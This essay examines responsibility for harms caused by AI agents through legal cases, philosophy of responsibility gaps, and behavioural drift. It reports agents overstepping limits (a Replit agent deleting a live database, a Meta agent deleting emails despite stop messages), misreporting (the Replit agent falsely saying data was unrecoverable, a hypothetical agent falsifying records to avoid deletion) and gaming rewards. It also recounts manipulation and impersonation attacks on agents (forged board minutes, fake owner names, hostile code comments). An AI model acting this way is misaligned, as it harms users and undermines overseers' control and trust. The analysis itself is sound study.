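In July 2025, the entrepreneur and investor Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from Replit, a software company, to build a program on top of a database of business contacts. He had set limits and written the important ones in capital letters. According to Huang, who relies on a report in Fortune, the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records on the ninth day and created 4,000 fake user records. It then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data.

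Huang attributes the incident to many operations that nobody challenged, but this explains only part of it. Deleting records from a live database is alarming on its own, and a single request for confirmation might have prevented it. Lemkin's instructions in capital letters evidently couldn't. Similarly, a researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent lost the instruction from its memory and deleted emails until she shut it down, despite her messages telling it to stop.

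Lemkin can perhaps be criticized for leaving the agent with access to live data after he had begun to distrust it. But he had set limits, and he never approved the deletion. Much more of the blame belongs to whoever let the agent delete live records without confirmation.

Huang draws on a framework from Google DeepMind that would let people assign a task to an agent only if they could automatically verify the outcome. By that standard, a user who can't specify the outcome is giving the agent discretion rather than a task. The rule is too strict for everyday use because people can't formally specify, for example, what makes a good holiday. But it gives some reason to hold users responsible for more of the predictable results when they give an agent very broad discretion.

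### Delegating in order not to know

Some users may prefer to give an agent a broad licence because they would rather not ask for something dishonest themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways. In the second study, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results for those who delegated were very similar to those in the first study.

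| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to choose | Fully honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The number to report each time | about 95% |
| A program following rules | What to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | One of three sample datasets: honest, partly inflated or always six | about 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

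People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the lie, but vagueness can't be the whole explanation, since even those who had to write explicit rules cheated more than people who reported for themselves. The 15% figure warrants some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as fully honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. However, the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

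In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. By the writers' own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. Across this game and a similar one about taxes, human agents obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing, while language models obeyed roughly 60% to 95%. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Still, a manager who asks an employee to cheat risks a refusal, and she may lose that check if she asks a machine instead.

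Ignorance is a poor excuse when it is deliberate. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each dataset would do, most predicted correctly, so the participants who picked a dishonest dataset probably knew what it would lead the program to do. American law calls a similar idea willful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a person can count as knowing a fact if she believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

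Suppose the shop's manager suspects that the agent closes claims faster by refusing valid ones, but she keeps rewarding it for speed and asks her staff to leave the refusal rate out of her monthly report. She deserves about as much blame as if she had ordered the refusals. If it had never occurred to her that the agent might be gaining speed this way, she would be careless at most. An investigator could check her emails for signs of what she suspected, or ask the person who used to prepare the report.

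Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. For example, the refund agent's settings page could require the manager to enter the highest rate of wrongful refusals she would accept before she could save a speed target. She could still enter 5%, but the page would record her name next to the number.

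## Whether the agent itself can be responsible

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrongly said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. In fact, the airline didn't accept claims after the journey. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer.

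### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission".

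Those words were Rivers's reading of the airline's argument, though they are often attributed to the airline itself. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California legislators, quotes a BBC report that makes this mistake. Taken literally, the argument would have freed the airline from liability even for what its human staff told customers.

Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees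 brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline's defence was weak because it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. "Part of the website" is also a better description of a chatbot that explains a policy than of an agent that decides claims. Still, Air Canada's argument would probably fail for the invented shop too, because the shop owes the kettle customer her refund under its own contract with her.

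### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California has since ruled out the argument by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 added, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from defending a civil case by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, and could apply to a trainer, an integrator, an operator or a user. The Senate's analysts knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, so the law was a precaution.

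Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text allows such evidence for other purposes. A defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, raise any other affirmative defence, and argue that another person or entity was at fault.

Suppose the invented shop is in California and a customer sues it for negligence. AB 316 bars the shop from defending itself by arguing that the agent became stricter on its own. The shop can still use replays to show that the agent would have refused her claim even with the memory it had at launch, or blame the integrator's design. It can also argue that no reasonable shop would have expected the agent to become stricter. A good lawyer will prefer this last defence, even though it is close to the forbidden one. But the shop will then face questions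 about what it tested and how it monitored the agent, and the answers may defeat the defence. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 removes one defence without making anybody liable, so the customer still has to prove the rest of her case.

### An agent has nothing to lose

The law can make a company pay for an agent's decision without settling whether the agent deserves blame. An article on AIhub warns against confusing technical autonomy, the ability to operate without constant human direction, with moral autonomy. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant define moral autonomy as acting on principles one has reflected on and endorsed. The article says no current AI system can do this.

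*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) makes a more practical argument. A person who misuses her authority may lose her job, her professional standing or her freedom, and she knows this before she acts. An AI agent has none of these to lose. If it causes harm, engineers may retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, and the organisation may have to pay. These measures can improve later decisions, but fear of them didn't influence the agent when it acted.

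DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, but this would hide the error that the scientists need to see. A scientist who took this shortcut would know that it might damage her career. The agent may predict that the shortcut will hide a problem and take it anyway, if the deployment rewards it strongly enough for finishing the job.

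The invented refund agent might similarly write in its notes that wrongful refusals drive customers away, and even that the shop replaces agents that make too many mistakes. It can predict these consequences without having a stake in them. How much the predictions affect its decisions depends only on its training, instructions and memory.

Future agents might have a lasting interest in their own survival or reputation. DeBardeleben accepts that penalties could then influence them, but he doubts that anyone should build agents this way, because such agents might resist shutdown or hide their defects. Suppose the shop announces that it will delete the refund agent if more than 3% of its refusals of valid claims are discovered. An agent that wanted to survive could pay more of those claims, but it could also record the refusals as correct.

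The argument explains why punishment wouldn't deter an agent, but it doesn't show that an agent can't deserve blame. No court can punish a man who commits a murder on the last night of his life, but he is still to blame if he understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself. If agents don't deserve blame, it must be because they lack the right kind of understanding or control. DeBardeleben takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious or have moral status.

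### The comparison with corporations

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that machines could be responsible. People blame companies for oil spills and frauds even though a company has no feelings of its own. On a functional account of agency, something is an agent if it represents its surroundings and acts on them to pursue goals. A company can do this through its staff and procedures, and an AI system might do it through software.

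Responsibility requires more than agency. In earlier work, List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a morally significant choice, have the ability and the relevant evidence to judge the options, and control which option it takes. Consciousness is not one of the conditions. List tentatively concludes that AI systems could, in some circumstances, meet the requirements for moral agency. He suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone else has taken on the liability, or both.

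There is some evidence that current systems have the simpler, goal-directed kind of agency. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) asked an agent to build a small web server with a login system, and over 50 trials they created obstacles such as missing software, blocked file access and corrupted settings. The agent almost never repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, and even when it gave up, it never substituted an easier goal.

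Courts often infer a person's purpose from this kind of persistence. But the experiment covered only one programming task, and an agent can pursue a goal persistently without being able to judge whether the goal is right. Gervais and Nay don't think their results show that an AI system can be blamed.

The invented refund agent meets List and Pettit's conditions only in part. Deciding whether a customer gets money she is owed is a morally significant choice, even if the amount is only $60. A current language model can explain, when asked, why refusing a valid claim is wrong, although philosophers disagree about whether it understands the explanation. Control is harder to establish, because the agent's memory biases it towards refusals and it has no routine for checking its decisions against the principle it can explain.

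Companies do have such routines, at least on paper, including audits, complaints departments and boards of directors. They also have people who can read a judgment and change a policy. According to a law article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. Under the law, these people can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced, but an AI agent may have no such officeholder.

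The comparison therefore gives a better reason to hold the shop responsible than to hold its refund agent responsible. The shop is already a group agent in List's sense, and the refund agent is part of how it makes decisions. If the refund agent can't notice that its own standards have changed, the shop can assign a person to watch for such changes.

### Whom agents treat as their owner

An employee who owes duties to an employer has to know who the employer is. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that AI agents can be surprisingly bad at this. They gave agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. Each agent had an owner who had set it up and could change its permissions. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Some agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, a model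 whose weights anyone can download.

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look obviously harmful. After an outsider claimed to be in a hurry, one agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. In another test, a researcher changed his display name to the owner's. The agent noticed the trick in the original chat, where it could compare account numbers. But when he opened a new private chat under the same false name, it accepted him as its owner, deleted its memory files and gave him administrative access.

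Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. One reason is that a language model receives instructions and ordinary information in the same stream of text, so it can't reliably tell whether a sentence has authority behind it. A note in the agent's instructions can name the owner, but the model can't verify who is speaking.

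Agents also refused some improper requests. One wouldn't forge an email's sender address, even after a researcher insisted the exercise was harmless. Another declined to alter stored emails. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher was trying to learn about their file systems, and the second agreed to be more careful. The study shows that serious failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers chose cases that exposed weaknesses, and the agents were early prototypes with very broad permissions.

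These results count against treating current agents as responsible employees, because an agent that can't reliably identify the person it serves can hardly owe that person loyalty. They don't settle the philosophical issue, since human employees also fall for impersonators and may still be to blame. But an employee can usually check with the manager directly, while a refund agent may have no independent way to verify a customer's claim that the manager has approved a refund.

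The experiments also show why it is hard to blame the agent alone. In one case, an outsider persuaded an agent to erase its local email setup to protect a secret. The owner had to reinstall it, and the secret remained in the online mailbox. Shapira and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the fault lies with the outsider, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software or the company that trained the model. The outsider seems most to blame for pressing the agent to erase the setup, though the owner and developers had made the damage easy to cause.

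### Legal status

A legal person can have its own rights and duties, such as owning property or being a defendant. An entity doesn't need a mind to be a legal person. The law gives companies this status because it is useful, and could give it to AI agents for the same reason.

#### Status, attribution and governance

Gervais and Nay separate three issues that people often mix up. Status concerns whether something is a legal person. Attribution concerns who the law treats as having performed an act or had an intention. Governance covers the arrangements for managing risk and compensating victims, including liability rules, regulation and insurance.

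A court can attribute an agent's conduct to a company without making the agent a legal person. Gervais and Nay cite *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which a US appeals court treated the recommendations of TikTok's algorithm as the company's own expressive conduct. Because TikTok was the defendant, the court did not have to decide whether the algorithm was a legal person.

They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. These could matter if a customer accused the hypothetical shop of deliberate deception, because the manager never intended to cheat anyone.

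| Factor | What supports treating the conduct as intentional | The invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses methods that no person specified | It decides claims without asking and became stricter without an instruction |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing an aim | It keeps closing claims quickly, but nobody has tested how it handles obstacles |
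| Inducement of reliance | Its design predictably leads people to trust it | Customers may accept a refusal because it comes from the shop |
| Opacity | Nobody can adequately explain or reconstruct its behaviour | Replays may reveal the effects of the memory and the reward |
| Deployment context | The setting is risky or the people affected are vulnerable | Most claims involve small sums and ordinary shoppers |

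A court could reasonably go either way on the refund agent, because Gervais and Nay don't say how much each factor should count. Opacity is also a strange factor. If nobody can explain a decision, that may be a good reason to make the company prove more, but it isn't evidence that anyone or anything intended the result.

Gervais and Nay argue that attributing intentions to software does not make it a person under another name, because the attribution applies only for a particular legal purpose. A court could treat the agent's conduct as intentional in a civil case and still refuse to do so in a criminal one. The agent would gain no right to own property or sue, and the company would remain responsible. This seems better for the kettle customer than suing an agent that has no money.

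#### Personhood as a practical tool

Leibo and colleagues think some agents may need a limited form of legal personhood. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can assign separately. Society could require an agent to pay compensation, for example, without giving it the right to vote or first settling whether it is conscious.

Leibo and colleagues compare AI agents to ships. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent later harms someone, a court could seize its money or order its software shut down.

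It would be simpler to require every agent to have a responsible owner. Leibo and colleagues object that owners can die or disappear, and that an owner who can be found may deny having controlled or foreseen the agent's decision. They are right that ownerless agents would be hard to deal with, but seizing one may not help much because, unlike a ship, it could copy itself and continue under a new name. They propose lasting digital identities and financial stakes to prevent this, but people who want to hide their ownership have little reason to register an agent.

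Personhood could also help owners avoid paying. Leibo and colleagues describe the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with, which capped the owner's liability at the fund's value. They suggest a modern version in which an agent must have registered capital or insurance. By the end of the year, the invented shop's agent was wrongly withholding $30,000 or more each month. If the shop put $10,000 into such a fund and the law copied the Roman cap, the fund would cover at most a third of one month's withheld money. At present, customers can claim against everything the shop owns. Compulsory insurance without a cap would protect them better, and it wouldn't require the agent to be a legal person.

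The law article quoted by Marginal Revolution sorts agents into three groups: those that one firm builds and deploys, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. The refund agent belongs to the second group. The argument for personhood is much stronger for the third group, but the article maintains that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient even there.

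#### Dogs and state laws

People at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have compared AI agents with dogs, whose owners are responsible for what they do. A dog can choose to chase a cyclist against its owner's wishes, but the cyclist still claims against the owner. Under the traditional American rule, the owner is strictly liable if she knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. Many states make owners liable even for a first bite.

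The comparison highlights what the manager of the invented shop knew about her agent. If she had already seen it reject valid claims, she would resemble the owner of a dog that had bitten someone. Gervais and Nay also use the animal comparison, but note that nobody engineers an animal's goals. An AI agent has designers whose choices an investigator can examine, so the dog comparison may understate the responsibility of the trainer and integrator.

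Some American states, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. The laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment. In these states, a customer couldn't sue the refund agent as a legal person, but the laws don't specify whether she should sue the trainer, the integrator or the shop.

An AI system that is denied legal personhood may still be able to act through a company, which is already a legal person. According to Gervais and Nay, the law of several states lets AI systems operate limited liability companies without continuous human oversight. The company could own property and make contracts even though the software couldn't. A 2025 Ohio bill would address this problem more directly by barring AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers.

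### Whether a responsibility gap remains

If the agent bears no responsibility for a harm, the people around it may still not be fully responsible. Matthias had raised this possibility for learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and its commander didn't choose this one. The machine can't suffer, so Sparrow thought punishing it would make no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths.

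Sparrow's conclusion is hard to apply to the invented shop, because a wrongly refused kettle claim is much less serious than a killing and the shop can put it right by paying $60. The customer may still reasonably want to know whether anyone treated her unfairly.

#### Four kinds of gap

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that blame is only part of the problem. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, and a solution to one may not solve the others.

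A culpability gap exists when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody fairly deserves it. At the invented shop, the size of the gap depends largely on whether the manager should have compared each month with the first. If a competent manager would have, the shop's manager deserves some blame and the gap is smaller.

The moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer understand or explain their own part in a decision. The clerk has this problem if a customer asks why he confirmed the decision to refuse her and he can only repeat the agent's one-line reason. A readable record of the decision might give her a better explanation, but blaming the manager wouldn't.

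A public accountability gap arises when citizens can't get an adequate explanation from public institutions. The kettle case doesn't create one because the shop is private. A tax office would create one if it used a similar agent to refuse refunds and its officials couldn't explain the refusals to taxpayers or parliament.

The active responsibility gap concerns people's duties before any harm occurs. The integrator may assume the shop will monitor the agent's memory, while the shop assumes the integrator has tested it, so neither takes responsibility for preventing wrongful refusals. A written agreement about who checks the memory could close this gap without settling any dispute about blame.

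Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap but accepts gaps in accountability and active responsibility. That fits the invented shop fairly well, since it is easier to show that explanations and checks were missing than that no one was to blame.

#### Philosophers who doubt the gap

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. He argues that people can be responsible because they are in command, even when they don't make the final decision. Similarly, the shop's manager didn't decide the kettle claim, but she chose the reward for speed and could have changed it at any time. This answers the objection that she lacked control, but she may still say that she had no reason to suspect a problem.

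Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies. People can hold someone responsible by asking for reasons, judging the values behind an act, or demanding a remedy. Some of these responses can be directed at a machine. The kettle customer might ask the refund agent to explain itself, and the shop might correct it by deleting the bad lessons from its memory. On DeBardeleben's view, however, deleting those lessons would be engineering, because the agent would have no stake in the correction. The customer may also still want an answer from a person.

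Peter Königs doubts the gap's importance more than its existence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he asks those who worry about gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they matter. The invented shop shows why this is difficult. If the manager knowingly took an unreasonable risk with the agent, she is responsible for taking it. If she took every reasonable precaution, the wrongful refusals look much like an ordinary accident. Anyone worried about the gap then has to explain why they are morally worse than refusals caused by an unforeseeable fault in a conventional computer.

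One possible answer is that the refund agent weighed the customer's evidence and rejected her claim, whereas a broken computer makes no judgement about her. A person who judged her claim unfairly would owe her an apology. But if the refund agent isn't a moral agent, it can't have wronged her in the way a person could. This answer may therefore already treat the agent as a person, which is what it needs to justify.

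Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a shortage. On this view, many people may be responsible for the same harm, and the practical difficulty is dealing with all of them. In the invented case, several people could be responsible. According to AIhub's article, human decisions lie behind every training run, permission and deployment, and calling a failure "autonomous" draws attention away from those decisions.

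But listing the human decisions doesn't show that anyone was at fault, since each could have been reasonable given what the person making it knew. To show there is no culpability gap, one has to find a choice that someone should have made differently. At the invented shop, the strongest candidate is still the decision to compare each month only with the month before.

#### Gaps that might be welcome

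In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be good. He discusses choices in which every option violates a serious moral demand. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty whichever patient she saves. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare her unfair blame and some of the guilt. Danaher accepts that delegation has drawbacks, but thinks the benefits may sometimes outweigh them.

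Ordinary refunds aren't tragic choices, because the invented shop can pay every valid claim. Leaving the decision to an agent therefore spares nobody a dilemma. Suppose instead that the shop has 50 replacement heaters during a dangerous cold spell and 80 customers whose heaters have failed. If an agent chose who got one, the clerk wouldn't have to turn away 30 people himself. But someone would still have to decide whether the agent should favour the elderly, families with babies or the customers who wrote first.

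Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving high-stakes decisions of this kind to AI undermines people's sense of responsibility for their communities and risks degrading human dignity. A customer without heating might accept a refusal more readily from a clerk who had listened to her than from software that had ranked her 51st. But the clerk would have a very bad day, and might feel guilt he didn't deserve. Danaher's argument is strongest if the shop has publicly chosen a fair rule and uses the agent only to apply it, but the people who chose the rule are still responsible for it.

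## How an agent's behaviour and permissions drift

Over its first year, the refund agent at the invented shop became more than five times as likely to refuse a valid claim, although nobody had chosen a stricter rule. This is an example of behavioural drift, in which an agent moves away from its assigned job in steps too small to stand out. In permission creep, an agent's access or authority extends bit by bit beyond the purpose it was granted for. To notice either, a person has to compare the present with a baseline, such as the agent's behaviour in its first month.

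A rise in an agent's refusals could have several causes. Its memory may have filled with bad examples, for instance, or the trainer may have replaced the model. A different person is best placed to notice each cause.

### Memory that feeds on its own decisions

The refund agent's model keeps nothing from one claim to the next, so it can use lessons from past claims only if they are in the agent's saved memory. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company had its model Claude run a small shop in its offices. The agent needed a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history would have been too long for the context window. A person or a rule therefore has to select what an agent keeps, and that selection can bias its decisions.

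The integrator in the invented case chose to keep lessons from quickly closed cases. Suppose that in the first month the agent correctly pays 9,900 valid claims, and only a tenth of them close quickly, because most payments have to wait until the parcel comes back. They leave 990 lessons. The agent also wrongly refuses 100 claims, and 80 of these close quickly because the customers give up. Wrongful refusals are then 1% of its decisions on valid claims, but they supply

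80 / (990 + 80) = 7.5%

of the lessons. When a similar claim arrives the next month, the agent retrieves an example of a refusal that went smoothly and becomes slightly more likely to refuse. That refusal may leave another lesson. None of the lessons has to be false, since each accurately records that the customer never wrote back.

The integrator could have predicted this from the design before the shop bought the agent. The shop could have discovered it by reading a sample of the lessons, which are written in ordinary sentences. The trainer had no access to the lessons, and each customer sees only her own refusal.

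A long session can have a similar effect even if the agent saves nothing, because earlier messages stay in the context and influence later answers. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Each agent received 12 programming requests in random order and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One version told it to write passwords into the code for convenience, and another told it to leave them out. Other versions set usefulness against privacy, and speed against security. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued against the instruction, some as friendly tips from a colleague and others as warnings about auditors and fines. Three models each went through every version ten times with the comments and ten times without, for 360 runs in total.

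The models mostly abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy. When told to pass on customer records without anonymizing them, GPT-5 mini always obeyed if the comments were absent and almost never if they were present. When told to skip a security check for speed, it was disobeying in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke an instruction without pressure, but it too disobeyed after comments about privacy and passwords. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 dropped an instruction to anonymize records in response to comments that the raw data was more useful.

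"Drift" here means that the agent became less likely to follow the operator's instruction as arguments against it accumulated. The code didn't necessarily get worse, and a security engineer would approve of many of these violations. Anyone who can add text to an agent's working material could exploit this. At the invented shop, a false note in the order system warning that receipts contain protected personal data might persuade the agent to stop asking for them.

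The experiment is less informative about the passage of time. Each new request brought more hostile comments and a longer context, so their effects are hard to separate. Without the comments, violations clearly increased only when the instruction was to write passwords into the code, and a second check suggested that those violations were mistakes rather than deliberate choices. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their programs were small and their either-or choices somewhat contrived. Twelve requests are also far fewer than an agent would handle in a year.

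### The vending business that stopped charging

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine run by Claude in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The journalist Joanna Stern described the result in an article that To Vima republished. The agent, called Claudius, ordered goods, set prices and talked to customers in the newsroom's chat. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products. The machine had no sensors, so Stern stocked it and logged its contents herself.

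At first only a handful of people were in the chat, and Claudius was strict. Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* quotes it refusing to order PlayStation 5s "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Her colleague Rob Barry then cited a fake company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

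After a week, Anthropic switched Claudius from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. For a while Claudius turned down requests for discounts. Then Long produced a forged document saying that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's staff, along with the minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. In the minutes, the board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted this, and everything was free again. The business lasted three weeks and ended bankrupt.

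*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon study of reported incidents, classifies this as drift and describes a gradual move away from the profit goal over the three weeks. Stern's account only partly supports this. Claudius collapsed within days, recovered and collapsed again, and both times people were deliberately trying to break it. Her colleagues seem to have succeeded more by fraud than by gradually wearing it down, although 140 messages of persuasion involve some of both.

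Anthropic and Andon Labs thought Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up with conversations. They could have checked this by sending Barry's demand to a fresh copy of the agent. If the fresh copy had also stopped charging, the weakness would have been there from the start. Anthropic also said that this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use, so commercial agents may not give in as easily.

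Anyone in the newsroom could see that the prices were zero, but the refund agent's change is much harder to see because most customers still get their money and the others have no way of knowing about each other.

### Refunds that earned good reviews

A real customer-service agent went wrong in the opposite direction, by approving refunds outside company policy. IBM discovered the problem, according to a 2026 CNBC report summarised by the Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV. The agent had received positive reviews for such decisions and began to optimize for reviews instead of following the policy.

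The summary omits the company's name, how much it lost, how long this lasted and, most important for an investigator, how the reviews reached the agent. If the integrator had the agent save reviews in its memory, each improper refund that earned a good review would have become an example to follow. Customers who had been properly refused would have left poor reviews or none, so the examples would have favoured generosity. If the operator had instead made good reviews the agent's target, the agent could have been too generous from the first day, before learning anything, with nobody noticing until later. Or someone may have used the reviews to retrain the model, which would have changed its weights.

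People who receive money they aren't owed seldom complain, so the company's complaints department would probably have noticed nothing. Its accountants were better placed to notice, because the refund total must have risen. At the invented shop, however, the accountants would see refund costs falling and might well be pleased, while complaints piled up elsewhere.

Another case from the same report shows how an agent's results can change when the agent doesn't. A drinks manufacturer introduced new holiday labels. Its AI system didn't recognize them, treated them as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of extra cans. The system may have behaved exactly as it had the month before. The person who ordered the labels could have warned whoever ran the system, if either had known that the change mattered.

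### A new model under old instructions

An agent's behaviour can change when the trainer replaces the model, even if the operator leaves the instructions untouched. Suppose the shop's instructions tell the agent to refuse a claim if the receipt is unreadable. The old model accepted a smudged receipt if it could read the date and the price, but the new one takes "unreadable" more literally and refuses the claim. The trainer knows when it released the new model, and the integrator knows when the agent began using it, but the shop may not find out unless one of them tells it.

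There is little evidence on how an agent's behaviour drifts. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, note that an agent's character can shift when its model is updated. They propose testing each new version on the same set of scenarios, much as programmers rerun their tests after changing a program. However, their preliminary results compare different personalities built on one model, not successive versions of a model.

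The coding experiment offers some indirect support. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 received the same instruction to put speed before security and the same comments opposing it. GPT-5 mini ended up disobeying the instruction every time, while Haiku 4.5 hardly ever did. A company that replaced one model with the other would therefore change how reliably its agent followed the same instructions. However, these models come from different developers, and two versions from the same developer may be more alike.

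#### Edits that nobody adds up

An agent's behaviour may change in a way nobody chose, even though someone decided on every edit to its instructions and tools. In March, a manager at the invented shop tells the agent to keep its messages short. In May, someone removes the tool for requesting a second photograph, because waiting for customers slows claims down. In August, a third person tells the agent to treat incomplete claims as refused. Each edit makes sense on its own, but together they mean that the agent refuses a customer with a blurred receipt, when it would once have asked for a better picture. Any of the three people could have noticed this by testing a few old claims after their edit, but each was probably checking only their own change.

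The office vending business shows how much such edits can matter. For the second phase of the experiment in its own offices, Anthropic gave Claudius new tools, including one that let it collect payment before ordering an item, and introduced Seymour Cash. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. These changes were deliberate and mostly helpful. But Anthropic made several at once and also changed the model, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. An operator investigating an unwelcome change in an agent's behaviour would have the same difficulty.

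### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Permission creep can happen without any change in how the agent behaves. Somebody grants access for a particular job, and nobody withdraws it when the job ends or circumstances change. Later the agent uses that access for something else.

Suppose the clerk in the shop example originally had to confirm every refusal above $50. To clear a backlog after Christmas, the manager raised the limit to $100, meaning to keep it there for a few weeks, but forgot to lower it. Under the old limit, the $60 kettle refusal would have gone to the clerk. By December, most of the staff think $100 has always been the rule. The manager could have prevented this by putting an end date on the change, and anyone could have caught it by comparing the agent's current permissions with the reasons on file.

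Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which the original permission was harmless. Microsoft's Copilot assistant could retrieve code that developers had published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After some owners made their code private or deleted it, Copilot kept returning stored copies from more than 20,000 projects, including passwords and other secrets. The owners had granted no new permission and couldn't see the stored copies, though Microsoft could. In another case, Apple paid $95 million to settle allegations that its assistant Siri had recorded conversations when nobody had said the words that activate it. Apple didn't admit liability, so the case is weaker evidence that a permission expanded.

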